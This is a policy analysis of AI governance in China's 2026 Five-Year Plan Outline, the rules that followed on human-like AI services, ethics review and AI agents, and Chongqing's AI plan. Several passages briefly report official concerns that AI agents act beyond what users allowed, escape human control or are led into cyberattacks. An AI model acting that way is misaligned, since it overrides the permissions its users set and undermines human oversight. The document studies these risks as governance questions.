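Most of the new material is in chapter 14, the last chapter in the Outline's part on Digital China. The chapter's introduction repeats the call to strengthen AI governance and also calls for a "beneficial, safe and fair" environment for development. Section 1 is about data and section 3 is about international cooperation. Section 2, which governs AI systems, is headed "Improve scientific and effective supervision mechanisms" (完善科学有效监管机制). The heading uses the word for supervision, *jianguan* (监管), which the State Council's AI Plus Opinions did not apply to AI systems.

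The section opens with a promise to improve the "safety supervision framework for new technologies and new forms of business" (健全新技术新业态安全监管框架). The July 2024 order was to "establish an AI safety supervision system" (建立人工智能安全监管制度). The new wording keeps "safety supervision" but replaces "establish" with "improve", "system" with "framework", and AI with new technologies and forms of business in general. The clause clearly covers AI, since most of what follows is about AI or online platforms, but a ministry could still act on it by writing rules for data trading or live-stream shopping.

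The same sentence calls for graded management of how people apply technology. Presumably a tool that helps doctors diagnose cancer would face stricter rules than one that recommends shoes. This is sensible, but one general-purpose model could power both products. TC260's proposed capability threshold would avoid this problem.

The Five-Year Plan next repeats the Recommendations' list of four instruments, from laws to ethical norms, but replaces "relevant" (相关) with "in the field of AI" (人工智能领域). It then lists algorithm filing, transparency management and safety assessment as systems to improve.

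Algorithm filing and safety assessment already existed. The State Council wanted to "optimise" them in August 2025, but the Outline uses the verb 健全, which suggests filling gaps, although officials could fill gaps and cut paperwork at the same time. The term "transparency management" is vaguer. It might mean labelling synthetic media, which the rules already require, or making developers disclose how they trained and tested a model, which would be a much bigger step.

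The plan's language is most tentative on rights and liability. It proposes to "explore" (探索) rules on who owns what AI generates and on how developers, operators and users share responsibility. If a hospital's AI assistant misses a tumour, for example, responsibility could fall on the developer that trained the model, the company that ran the service, or the doctor who accepted the answer. Clear liability would give whoever had to pay a reason to test more carefully, so the rules would serve safety as well as commerce.

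The plan then calls for "promoting the establishment" of a system for managing AI risks over the technology's whole life cycle (推动建立人工智能全生命周期风险管理制度). This is the clause closest to the 2024 order, and it again uses "AI", "establish" and "system", this time in one phrase. But the 2024 order was for a system of supervision, which requires a regulator. The new system is for "risk management", which a company can largely do for itself.

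The extra verb 推动, to promote or push for, also weakens the commitment. The plan says just "establish" for housing safety, as the Recommendations had, and for a system of reasonable use of AI training data. In the next section of chapter 14, it uses 推动建立 ("promote the establishment of") for a global framework for AI governance, which China cannot establish alone. Using the phrase for a domestic system suggests that the drafters expected several bodies to be involved, or were less sure of the result.

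Readers of English may miss this because EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a translation by a technical-assistance project on Chinese legal reform, has "advance a full-lifecycle AI risk management system", which could refer to a system that already exists. It also translates *anquan* as "safety" in the supervision framework but as "security" in the assessments and monitoring a few lines later.

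The Outline does not define the life cycle. TC260 had described protections running from design to maintenance. If the new system also began at the design stage, it could extend state control to model training and companies' internal use of models, which the 2023 measures on generative AI exempt.

The plan also calls for a risk control system covering safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Xi had set these three tasks in April 2025, but the Recommendations left them out. Concordia AI concluded from their return that official interest in AI emergencies would probably stay high for years. In a *People's Daily* article during the NPC session, Miao Wei, a former industry minister, made a more concrete proposal than the plan's, for an emergency mechanism shared by several departments, with regular drills.

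Section 2 also makes clear what the Recommendations meant by "improve supervision". The Outline applies *jianguan* ("supervision") there to platform companies' data, algorithms, traffic and rules. However, the section's heading seems to use the same loose phrase for AI as well.

| Subject | Recommendations, October 2025 | Outline, March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance | Strengthen it | Strengthen it, together with rules on data | Copied |
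| Laws, policies, application rules, ethics | Improve "relevant" ones | Improve those "in the field of AI" | Copied, slightly sharper |
| Safety supervision | Not mentioned for AI | Improve the framework for new technologies | Added |
| Filing, transparency, safety assessment | Not mentioned | Improve all three | Added |
| Ownership and liability | Not mentioned | Explore rules | Added |
| Life-cycle risk management | Not mentioned | Promote the establishment of a system | Added |
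| Monitoring, warning, emergency response | Not mentioned for AI | Improve a system covering all three | Added, from Xi's 2025 speech |
| Platform companies | "Improve supervision" | Supervise their data, algorithms, traffic and rules | Sharpened |

The section ends with a promise to crack down on data abuse, deepfakes and leaks of private information. Concordia AI pointed out that these are the only specific risks in the plan's governance clauses and called them "a narrow slice" of the whole. All three are things people do with technology, and Chinese authorities were already policing them. The section does not mention models that deceive their operators or help someone build a weapon.

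Concordia AI nevertheless thought it sensible for a five-year document to set up general mechanisms instead of listing dangers. AI changes so quickly that a list written in 2026 could look outdated by 2030. But the worst risks on TC260's list, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, were unlikely to go out of date, and mentioning either would have made clear to ministries that the new system had to cover more than fraud and privacy.

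Delegates meeting in Beijing at the same time were much less reserved. Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the security company Qi-Anxin, warned that AI with "superhuman" abilities and broad permissions could escape human control and make cyberattacks far easier. Zhou Hongyi, founder of its competitor 360, warned of "hacker agents". Both had a commercial interest in calling for more AI in cyber defence, which their companies sell, but the danger they described was real. A delegate from China Telecom shared their concern and proposed a dedicated law.

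### Testing models and exploring general AI

Chapter 12, on computing power, algorithms and data, calls in one line for establishing and improving a system for evaluating model capabilities (建立健全模型能力评估体系), which could matter a great deal for safety. The line follows sentences on better model designs, cheaper training and faster adoption, so the system is probably meant to provide benchmarks that help buyers and officials compare products. Still, a regulator can't set stricter rules for the most capable models without some way of measuring capability, and a test of how well a model writes software also partly measures how well it could attack software. If the internet regulator had access to the results, it could use them to supervise models, even if the system was built for industrial policy.

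Earlier in the same section, the plan encourages work on AI agents, embodied intelligence and swarm intelligence, and calls for "exploring" paths towards 通用人工智能. The term can mean either general-purpose AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in American usage is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Concordia AI found no other use of the term in a major national policy document since the Political Bureau mentioned it briefly in 2023, and stressed how cautious the wording was.

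Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, preferred the term "general-purpose" AI in her contribution to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan. She noted that the premier's work report omitted the subject, and concluded that Beijing considered it worth pursuing but not urgent. This may explain why the drafters attached no safety conditions to the search for such AI, such as the extra tests or limits one might want for a system far more capable than today's. The life-cycle clause in chapter 14 would presumably still apply to it.

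The plan also includes some safety research. Box 8, a list of frontier research projects, has an AI entry that begins with high-performance chips and basic software, then lists algorithms that can explain their results, and ends with "AI data governance and safety technology" (安全技术). Research on explanation could help inspectors understand why a model behaves as it does. The previous five-year plan had already called for innovation in AI safety technology, as Concordia AI acknowledged after announcing in a heading that AI safety had entered the five-year plan for the first time. The 2026 plan adds governance systems around the research.

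### AI Plus without the percentages

Chapter 13 of the Outline copies the Recommendations' call for AI Plus almost in full, including the aim of seizing the commanding heights of industrial AI. Box 10 lists the same six areas, from science to global cooperation, as the State Council's AI Plus Opinions of August 2025. Concordia AI found many formulations nearly identical to those in the Opinions.

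The plan does not include the State Council's two percentage targets for AI adoption, though those targets remained in effect. None of the plan's 20 headline indicators is about AI, whether its adoption or its safety. The closest is the share of core digital industries in the economy, which should rise to 12.5% by 2030. The two security indicators measure grain and energy production.

A few deployment clauses are somewhat cautious. Government offices should introduce large models in a "safe, steady and orderly" way, and hospitals should adopt digital and intelligent tools in an "orderly" way. Elsewhere, box 10 describes officials using AI to supervise markets and workplaces, rather than supervising AI itself. The box also calls for China to encourage countries to write regulatory frameworks for AI together (共同制定监管框架). The plan thus applies the term *jianguan* (监管, regulation or supervision)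 more directly to AI abroad than to AI at home.

The Outline also promotes open-source AI without any matching precaution. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economics research centre, told DigiChina that China's plan and the American AI Action Plan were both positive about open source "despite safety risks". TC260 had voiced growing concern about the abuse of open-source models six months before the NPC approved the Outline. Once a developer has released such a model, no filing or assessment can recall the copies, so the missing precaution is one of the plan's more serious gaps.

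### Sandboxes and triggers

Chapter 5 of the Outline names two of the new supervision methods the Party had requested for industries of the future: "sandbox supervision" and trigger-based supervision (触发式监管). The same sentence calls for quick and convenient market access, which suggests that the drafters wanted to make room for new products more than to hold them back.

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explained both to DigiChina. In a sandbox, the state acts first by setting aside an area where companies can try something existing law does not allow. It then works out rules on liability, insurance and technical standards as the trials proceed. She gave driverless taxis as the clearest example. They had spread to more than 20 Chinese cities by March 2026, compared with six in the United States, although American companies had begun experimenting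 years earlier.

Under trigger-based supervision, regulators let companies go ahead and step in quickly once a concrete risk emerges. Zhang considered this permissive approach central to the early growth of China's internet economy and saw a similar attitude towards generative AI. More broadly, she argued that Chinese law serves as infrastructure for innovation, not only as a constraint on it.

She also acknowledged that regulators may delay broad action until a problem is highly visible and politically important, then intervene so sharply that they frighten investors. For safety, the delay matters more. Regulators get a clear warning with limited harm when a warehouse robot breaks a worker's arm, but they may get no warning before people die if a model helps someone make a pathogen. Triggers suit harms that start small and get reported. The monitoring system in chapter 14 could make triggers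 work better if it picked up near misses, but the plan does not connect the two.

In the same passage, the Five-Year Plan takes a more cautious approach to aircraft. It calls for stronger capacity to certify that new low-altitude aircraft are fit to fly, which means checking them before an accident happens. It also calls for new laws on biomedicine, intelligent driving and the low-altitude economy.

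### A firmer promise on jobs

The Recommendations had referred only to "new technologies", but the Outline names AI as a threat to employment. Chapter 41 tells officials to respond to its effects on jobs. Box 18 promises to "establish" a mechanism for surveying and dealing with those effects, with help for workers to keep their jobs, retrain or find new ones. Chapter 13 also calls for strengthening AI's "job-creating effect".

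Concordia AI regarded employment as a distinct and prominent concern of the plan, and noted that the government had announced a separate policy document on AI and jobs earlier in the year. The plan's wording supports this view, since the employment mechanism is to be "established", without the softer "promoting" used for the life-cycle risk system, and comes with three kinds of help. The plan leaves much more to be worked out on the risks of the models themselves.

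### Thirty mentions or 53

Outside readers gauged AI's importance in the plan by counting mentions of it, but their totals differed widely. Concordia AI examined "all 30 mentions". Chorzempa found 52, compared with six in the 2021 plan, and concluded that AI had gone from a sideshow to a key part of the government's ambitions.

The word 人工智能 appears 53 times in the Chinese text printed in the NPC's gazette, including headings and compounds such as "physical AI". Leaving out headings and counting each sentence only once reduces the total to 33. Concordia AI may have similarly counted passages instead of words. The increase since 2021 is large enough to appear under either method.

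The totals are less informative about governance. Of the 53 appearances, 17 are in box 10, partly because each of its six entries repeats "AI Plus" in its title. Only four are in the introduction to chapter 14 and the section on supervision. This ratio of about four to one is a poor measure of the plan's relative emphasis on AI Plus and AI governance, because shortening the six titles would change it.

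A word search for "AI" also misses some of the most important clauses, which don't use the term. The safety supervision framework applies to "new technologies", the evaluation system to "models", and the sandbox clause to "new forms of business". Counting mentions can reasonably show that AI has become a bigger subject, but it is a poor way to judge how strictly the state means to control it.

Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute instead based his reading on the plan's structure, telling DigiChina that AI was no longer one priority among many but "the organizing logic for a broad industrial transformation". He also described the technology agenda as more "security-driven" than the previous one, meaning that China wanted secure control of chips, software and computing power despite American export restrictions. Security in this sense does not require testing models for dangerous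 behaviour.

### The national security part

None of the Outline's 53 mentions of AI is in part 14, which covers national security and public safety. The Recommendations listed ten emerging domains for national security, including AI, but part 14 refers only to "emerging domains". AI is presumably still one of them, but an official would need to read the Recommendations to know that.

Two other clauses in part 14 could apply to AI. The chapter on economic security calls for better risk control in new industries and new uses of technology. Its section on cybersecurity calls for stronger protection of industrial control systems and of "new technologies and new applications". Mei Danowski, a cybersecurity analyst, told DigiChina that the plan built cybersecurity into every layer of digital development. These measures should make AI systems harder to hack, but they would do less to prevent harm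 from a model that is working as its operator intended.

The Outline's chapter on public safety covers food, drugs, workplace accidents and disasters. In 2024 the Party had put AI in the same item as these subjects. The Outline includes one other technology in this chapter, biotechnology, and promises to supervise its research, development and use strictly (严格生物技术研发应用监管), but it makes no such promise about AI.

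There may be a practical reason why the Outline has no second set of AI clauses under public safety. The officials who run digital policy already handle algorithm filing and safety assessments, so a second set might have created rival systems. But where the clauses appear could affect how hard officials work to carry them out. Under the Outline's last chapter, the government is to divide up responsibility for binding targets and for tasks in public services, environmental protection and security (安全保障), and make sure that each body does its share. For industrial development, it is to create favourable conditions and let the results follow.

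AI risk management could belong to either group, because its purpose is safety but it is in the part of the plan about digital growth. If the NDRC treats it as a security task, some ministry will have to answer for the life-cycle system by 2030. If the NDRC treats it as industrial development, officials can meet their obligations by making the business environment "healthy and orderly", and no ministry may ever become responsible for the system.

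## How the plan was applied in 2026

Within two months of the vote on the Outline, national agencies had issued two sets of AI rules and a policy document on AI agents. The rules cover all five systems the Outline named: algorithm filing, transparency, safety assessment, life-cycle risk management and emergency response. The Outline partly described work that ministries had already begun. The Cyberspace Administration published a draft of the most detailed rules, on AI services that imitate people, in December 2025, more than two months before the NPC voted.

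| Measure | Issuers | Date | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on human-like interactive services | Cyberspace Administration and four other bodies | Draft 27 December 2025; final 10 April 2026; in force 15 July | Fines of up to 200,000 yuan; orders to stop the service |
| Trial measures on AI ethics review | Industry ministry (MIIT) and nine other bodies | Early April 2026, in force at once | Only those in other laws |
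| Opinions on AI agents | Cyberspace Administration, NDRC and MIIT | 8 May 2026 | None of their own |
| Measures on digital virtual humans | Cyberspace Administration | Draft, spring 2026 | Not in force at that stage |

In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) adds MIIT standards for humanoid robots to this list. Its lawyers think the measures all respond to the same worry about how AI will affect people's minds and relationships once it has a personality, then a face, and finally a body.

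The first two measures contain most of the concrete duties.

| System in the Outline | Human-like services | Ethics review |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | File algorithms with the internet regulator, which checks the documents every year | Register ethics committees and listed high-risk projects on a national platform |
| Transparency | Label AI output and tell users they are not talking to a person | Show that the system's purpose, logic and risks are reasonably disclosed |
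| Safety assessment | Assess the service at launch, after major changes and above certain user numbers | Assess ethical risks for each application; outside experts re-examine listed types |
| Life-cycle risk management | Set safety requirements from deployment to closure | Review approved projects at least once a year, or every six months for listed types |
| Emergency response | Step in when a user is in danger; restrict or suspend a service with serious risks | Submit an emergency plan with each application |

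### The rules on human-like services

The rules on human-like services are the clearest example of what supervising AI meant in practice in 2026. They grew out of concern about foreign cases. The Carnegie Endowment recounted in February that Chinese policy circles often discussed the harm linked to Character.ai, an American companion app, although China had had no comparably publicised incident. TC260, a technical committee, then listed addiction to human-like AI among the risks in version 2.0 of its voluntary Framework, and the Cyberspace Administration acted on that concern in its draft three months later. The risk moved from the committee's list to an enforceable rule in about seven months.

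City-Yuwa (2026), a Japanese law firm, has translated the final text in full as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*. The rules apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication, and that offer the public in mainland China continuous emotional interaction. Customer service bots, work assistants, educational tools and research tools are exempt unless they also offer that kind of interaction. The Cyberspace Administration's December draft did not include the word "continuous", so it covered emotional interaction in general. The narrower scope excludes many ordinary products, but some general-purpose assistants could be hard to classify. If millions of people used an assistant for office work and some of them also confided in it every night, the developer would have to decide whether that made it a companion.

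A provider within the scope of the rules must, among other things:

- collect users' ages and the details of a guardian or emergency contact
- remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use
- let users leave at once, without the chatbot trying to keep them talking
- refuse to offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and get a parent's consent before offering other human-like services to children under 14
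- keep sensitive personal information from conversations out of model training, unless the user separately consents or the law provides otherwise

The regulators also ban providers from flattering users to the point of dependence or manipulating them into unreasonable decisions. If a user shows clear signs of suicide or self-harm, the provider must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. This duty is demanding because the provider has to detect the danger without raising too many false alarms, keep people available to act, and protect the user's privacy.

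The provider first assesses its own service and sends a report to the internet regulator's provincial office when it launches the service, adds human-like functions or makes major changes with new technology. It must also do so once it has a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or if a risk to national security or the public interest appears. The report must cover training data, safety measures, users' ages and hours of use, emergency handling, complaints, and the correction of earlier faults.

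The provincial office reviews these reports on paper every year and verifies the facts. If a provider has not done the assessment properly, the office must order a new one and may inspect the premises. App stores must also check that a companion app's assessment and filing are complete, and must refuse, flag, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. If regulators find a substantial risk or an accident has occurred, they can summon the company's legal representative and demand changes.

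Where no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a fault or commits a serious violation faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If someone's life or health has suffered, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, or at most about $30,000. Fines this small would hardly affect a large company, but regulators can also order it to stop the service or stop registering new users, which would do more damage. Other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, allow much larger fines for some of the same failures.

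In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong and Wang (2026) welcome the rules as China's first on the subject but find several concepts unclear. They want legislators to separate the duties of companies that run a companion service from those of companies that supply it indirectly. They consider the rules' criteria for vulnerable users too crude and propose taking mental condition into account. That seems right, since a depressed 30-year-old may need more protection than a pensioner in good mental health. They also propose a risk test before harm can occur. The rules require a self-assessment at launch but don't require an official to approve the result.

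None of the assessment's listed subjects concerns whether the underlying model could attack a computer network or help someone make a weapon. "Emergency response" here means helping a person in distress, and the life cycle begins with deployment, although separate duties apply to training data. The regulators built a fairly complete system of supervision for one kind of harm, with filing, assessments, inspections and penalties. They could use the same system for dangerous capabilities if they added the right tests.

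### Ethics committees inside developers

The ethics measures apply earlier, during research and development. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* translates them into English. Universities, companies and other organisations must set up an ethics committee if they do AI work that may threaten human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development. Organisations without a suitable committee can use an outside service centre. The project leader submits the research plan, the algorithms and data, and a risk assessment. At least five members attend a normal review meeting, and the committee has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. It can later suspend or end a project if the risks have grown.

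Committees must consider whether users can control and intervene in the system, whether it will hold up in extreme situations, and whether the developer has plans for monitoring and emergencies. These questions bear on loss of control. They also apply to work never offered to the public, which the 2023 measures on generative AI exempt. So the ethics measures come closest in this group to a life-cycle system that starts before a product exists.

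Three types of project need a second review by experts whom the authorities organise:

- systems that join humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms able to influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health

A model that is unusually good at finding software flaws does not clearly fit any of these types. Unless officials extend the list, its developer's own committee may make the final decision.

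Geopolitechs compares the arrangement to the regulation of pharmaceuticals or medical research. Medical research is the better comparison, because hospitals also use internal committees to review experiments, whereas a drug regulator itself decides whether a company may sell a medicine. The measures require an AI developer to let its committee work independently, but the developer chooses and pays the committee, which would cost its employer money by blocking an important model. The authorities receive annual reports and can investigate violations, but any penalty must come from other laws. They may also waive the expert review when another approval or filing procedure already covers ethics, which could exempt many public chatbots.

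### AI agents and the danger of losing control

The opinions on agents deal with a newer technology and are much closer to AI Plus. In an official Q&A, available in English as Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), the Cyberspace Administration described the opinions as a concrete measure for carrying out AI Plus and cited the programme's 70% target for 2027. The three agencies chose 19 areas of use to promote, including energy, health care, the courts and banking, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026).

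The same official named three dangers of giving agents autonomy and broad permissions: leaks of private information, actions beyond what the user allowed, and "behavioral loss-of-control" (行为失控). The Outline's governance clauses do not mention loss of control, and the Cyberspace Administration had removed a similar phrase from the rules on human-like services. Under the draft rules, the state would supervise these services to "prevent abuse and loss of control" (防止滥用失控), but the corresponding article in the final version ends by encouraging them to be a force for good.

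The danger probably came up again in May because of experience with AI agents. Huanqiu's *为何要给“会干活的AI”立规矩？* (2026), a commentary on a state media site, reports that OpenClaw and other agents had spread widely since the start of the year and that people had found ways to make them launch cyberattacks. An agent that trades shares or controls machinery can do damage before anyone reads its output. The agencies responded with product norms, bottom lines for safety and calls for industry self-discipline. But the opinions carry no penalties, so a regulator would have to use another rule to punish the maker of an unsafe agent.

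The state can act forcefully against other kinds of security risk. Just over two weeks before the opinions came out, the office that reviews foreign investment blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes general-purpose agents, and ordered the parties to undo the deal, according to PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. The decision protected Chinese control of a valuable technology but did not make the company's agents less likely to exceed their instructions.

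### More tasks for existing agencies

All three measures assign their tasks to existing agencies. The Cyberspace Administration coordinates supervision of human-like services, while the NDRC, MIIT, the police, and the market and publishing regulators supervise their own fields. The science ministry coordinates ethics supervision across all the sciences, and MIIT leads on AI ethics. Much of the routine work falls to provincial internet offices, which have to read every assessment report each year. The rules on human-like services give them no extra staff or money for this, although they require companies to employ enough people to manage content. If the number of services grows quickly, the offices could end up checking only that the paperwork is complete.

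This division of work follows from a choice to regulate AI one use at a time. In *全球人工智能治理趋势*, Yao and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University describe China's path as "scenario-based", with separate rules or standards for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI, human-like services and agents. They add that both China and the United States prefer not to legislate too early, to leave room for innovation.

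This approach could miss a case from their own discussion of risk. They cite Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic that found more than 10,000 high-risk software flaws in its first month of closed testing. If a Chinese developer kept a comparable model for its own staff, probably only the ethics measures would apply, and nobody outside the company would necessarily test the model first.

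The spring measures also do less for jobs than the Outline promised. Ethics committees must check for "algorithmic exploitation", and Geopolitechs describes audits of ride-hailing and delivery platforms that require a way for humans to override the algorithm. These checks help workers managed by algorithms, whereas the mechanism in the Outline is for people whose jobs AI may eliminate. At least one city tried to address that risk in its own plan.

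### Chongqing's goals for 2030

Chongqing, a provincial-level city in southwest China, adopted its AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), on 31 July. The city based it on its own five-year outline and the relevant national plans, so it is a good example of how the Outline's goals change between national and local plans. Of its 13 target indicators, 11 are about growth, technology or cooperation and two are about safety.

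| Subject | 2025 | Goal for 2030 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core industries of the smart economy | No figure | 250 billion yuan | Expected |
| Use of new-generation devices, agents and other applications | No figure | 90% | Expected |
| AI companies | 392 | 1,000 | Expected |
| Available AI computing power, in petaflops | 30,000 | 150,000 | Expected |
| Illegal information in training data | No figure | At most 5% | Binding |
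| Pass rate for content that models generate | No figure | At least 90% | Binding |
| Safety governance system and supervision framework | Not an indicator | "Basically" complete (基本健全) | General aim |

In Chinese planning, an "expected" target is a forecast the government tries to bring about, while a "binding" target is one it is responsible for meeting. So on paper, Chongqing's officials are more accountable for the safety of training data than for an industry worth about $37 billion. This partly addresses the concern that mayors have nothing to report on safety, but the national Outline has no AI safety indicator.

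The two binding targets are weaker than they first appear. A note under the table describes all the indicators as guidance and policy reference only. It is evidently meant mainly to reassure companies that the city will not cap their numbers, but it also casts doubt on how binding the targets are. The city does not specify which models the targets cover, who will take the samples or what will happen to a developer that fails. Both targets also measure content, so neither would reveal a dangerous ability such as hacking.

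The aim for the supervision framework is even harder to check. The city lists no components that must exist by 2030, and the word "basically" allows officials to declare success with important parts missing. The target for the number of AI companies doesn't give them that freedom. The 90% target for devices and agents is also vague, for the same reasons as the national target the city copied, but someone must at least produce a figure for it.

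The safety chapter commits the city to strict entry rules and continuing supervision for high-risk uses, with lighter treatment for the rest. The city also plans to monitor what models are capable of, test products before use, and regularly check chips, algorithm libraries and open-source models for risks. On these points the local plan is more specific than the Outline, and it applies *jianguan* (supervision) directly to AI. But it also proposes "observation periods" and transition periods before rules fully apply to new AI products, which would give companies time to grow before regulators intervened.

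### What the city removed from its draft

Chongqing's Development and Reform Commission, the local counterpart of the NDRC, had earlier released a consultation draft, *重庆市“十五五”“人工智能+”发展规划（2026-2030年）*. Like the final plan, the draft aimed for a "basically" complete supervision framework, but it added a criterion, full coverage of safety assessments in key industries and of compliance reviews for high-risk algorithms. The final plan omits this criterion and several of the draft's firmest safety measures.

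| Subject | Draft | Final plan |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | Generative models and agents able to influence opinion file or register with the internet regulator | Not mentioned |
| Ethics review | A veto over systems that discriminate, infringe rights or violate core socialist values | Strengthen ethics review |
| Highly autonomous agents | Compulsory stop switch and explainable logs | Explore limits on behaviour; build up risk control |
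| High-risk uses | Names medicine and finance; filing, testing and product recalls | Strict entry and continuing supervision |
| Enforcement | Joint inspections by internet, police, data and market regulators | A cross-department mechanism, with no agencies named |
| Jobs | Track occupations at high risk of replacement and publish early warnings | Establish and improve a mechanism for responding to AI's effects on jobs |

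Some of these cuts make little legal difference because national rules still require developers to file their algorithms and conduct ethics reviews. Officials may also have doubted that a municipal plan could force companies to install a stop switch or recall a product. The city also shortened the whole document, cutting concessions to business as well as controls. It dropped the draft's exemption of some low-risk experiments from compulsory assessment and its temporary immunity for companies in a regulatory sandbox.

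Dropping the stop switch requirement is still a loss, because the city's final plan encourages agents that keep learning and "evolve" on their own, and supports research on general AI with the same abilities. An agent that changes after its release may no longer behave as it did in the tests. The city would still develop a "circuit breaker" and "one-click control" as part of its cybersecurity defences, but it no longer requires developers to build a stop mechanism into each highly autonomous agent.

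The final plan also dropped the draft's list of work to watch, which named software outsourcing, legal and financial assistance, data entry and routine report writing. Without that list, officials have more freedom to choose what to monitor, and workers have less warning that their own occupation is at risk. The final plan still includes a platform that uses AI to predict unemployment.

The city's safety commitments mostly became less specific between the draft and the final plan, while some of its development targets rose. The goal for computing power went from 110,000 to 150,000 petaflops, and the goal for leading AI scientists and engineers from 20 to 50. The number of combined AI applications the city hopes to create fell from 300 to 200. The industry targets are not directly comparable, because the draft's 50 billion yuan covers only the core AI industry and the final plan's 250 billion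 covers the broader smart economy.

The final plan creates no new supervisory body and sets aside no budget for supervision, although it promises more vouchers to help companies pay for computing power. Chongqing will carry out the plan by improving its existing coordination mechanism for AI Plus. The draft named the planning, industry, science and big data departments to be strengthened within that mechanism, but not the internet regulator. By the time of the draft, seven generative AI services had completed filing in the city and six had registered, which may not have required a large staff. A city with 1,000 AI companies and agents in most homes and workplaces would need many more inspectors, and the plan does not explain where they would come from.

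## The 2024 and 2025 plenum texts compared

In both plenum texts, chapter XIII covers national security and item 51 covers public safety. The last sentence of the 2024 item orders the creation of an AI safety supervision system. The 2025 item covers many of the same dangers but does not mention AI. The table lists every passage in the Chinese texts that contains the term for artificial intelligence (人工智能).

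| Year | Chapter, item | Verb | Object | Accompanying subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | III, 8 | Improve | Policy and governance systems for strategic industries, including AI | Aerospace, biomedicine, quantum technology |
| 2024 | VII, 28 | Strengthen | Platforms for Belt and Road cooperation | Energy, taxation, disaster mitigation |
| 2024 | X, 40 | Improve | Mechanisms for developing and managing generative AI | Online opinion, protection of minors |
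| 2024 | XIII, 51 | Establish | An AI safety supervision system | Cybersecurity, biosafety, food and drugs, workplace accidents |
| 2025 | IV, 14 | Accelerate | Innovation in AI and similar technologies | Computing power, algorithms, data |
| 2025 | IV, 14 | Implement across the board | AI Plus | Science, industry, culture, public wellbeing, social governance |
| 2025 | IV, 14 | Strengthen | AI governance | Laws, policies, application rules, ethics |
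| 2025 | VII, 24 | Expand | Areas of Belt and Road cooperation | Green development, health, tourism |
| 2025 | XIII, 50 | Strengthen | National security capacity in AI and nine other domains | Nuclear energy, the deep sea, the polar regions |

### Four changes

The order to establish a safety supervision system has no counterpart in 2025, although "establish", "safety" and "supervision" all occur elsewhere in the text.

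The CPC Central Committee's *Recommendations for Formulating the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2025) call for stronger AI governance under the heading of Digital China. In 2024, the Party had used the word "governance" with AI only when promising to promote eight strategic industries, including AI. The 2025 text names four strategic emerging industries (new energy, new materials, aerospace and the low-altitude economy) and leaves AI out. By then the Party was treating AI mainly as a tool for every industry.

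The 2025 sentence on governance is broader than the 2024 order. A ministry could cite it when writing rules on copyright in AI output or a code of conduct for AI teachers, neither of which is safety supervision. But the sentence also requires less of officials, who can claim to have strengthened governance without giving any regulator power over a dangerous model.

The 2025 text also moves AI from the public safety item to a list of emerging domains of national security. In *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng had pointed out that the 2024 text treated AI safety as a matter of both public safety and national security, and that the Party's study materials stressed prevention in advance. The 2025 text treats it only as a matter of national security. The change matters in practice because public safety officials inspect companies and investigate accidents, whereas "national security capacity" mostly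 means what the state itself can do.

Item 51 of the 2024 Decision also called for better supervision and early warning in biosafety, and in the 2025 text biology, like AI, appears only in item 50's list. The drafters seem to have moved several new technologies together, so the move is weaker evidence of a decision about AI in particular. Cybersecurity is also in the list, but it kept a separate clause under public safety.

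The Party also dropped the 2024 clause on generative AI. The clauses next to it, on managing online content and protecting minors, remain in the 2025 chapter on culture. The internet regulator had been enforcing rules on what chatbots say since 2023 and went on to write more, so a clause can disappear while the policy behind it continues. The comparison with AI safety is limited, because the rules and the regulator for generative AI already existed, whereas for AI safety the Party had ordered something it thought was missing.

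### Four mentions, then eight

The Chinese word for AI appears four times in the 2024 Decision and eight times in the CPC Central Committee's 2025 Recommendations. The Decision has 60 items and the Recommendations have 61, so the number of items does not by itself explain the increase. However, the increase depends heavily on the unit of counting.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of the word 人工智能 | 4 | 8 |
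| Sentences that contain it | 4 | 5 |
| Items that contain it | 4 | 3 |
| Clauses on managing, supervising or governing AI itself | 2 | 1 |

The 2025 text mentions AI eight times, twice as often as the 2024 text, but in fewer items, because six of the eight mentions are in item 14, including four in the sentence on AI Plus. The last row requires some judgement, since a reader who thinks that "national security capacity" includes controlling AI systems would count two clauses in 2025 and find no change.

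The official English translation mentions AI more often than the Chinese text does. The translators wrote "embodied artificial intelligence (AI)" in item 8, where the Chinese has only "embodied intelligence", and added "AI" to a phrase about empowering every industry. By the end of item 14, the English text mentions AI eight times and the Chinese six.

Counts of AI mentions in the five-year plans also vary. Chorzempa found six in the 2021 plan, while The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026), drawing on South China Morning Post reporting, gives 11. The increase to 52 in 2026 is therefore almost ninefold by the first count and less than fivefold by the second.

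The plenum counts show only that AI became a larger subject in the Party's economic planning between July 2024 and October 2025, with nearly all the growth in one item on digital policy. They provide very little evidence about safety, because the 2024 text ordered a new institution in a single mention, while four mentions in one 2025 sentence all concern the same deployment programme.

### What happened to the other 2024 orders

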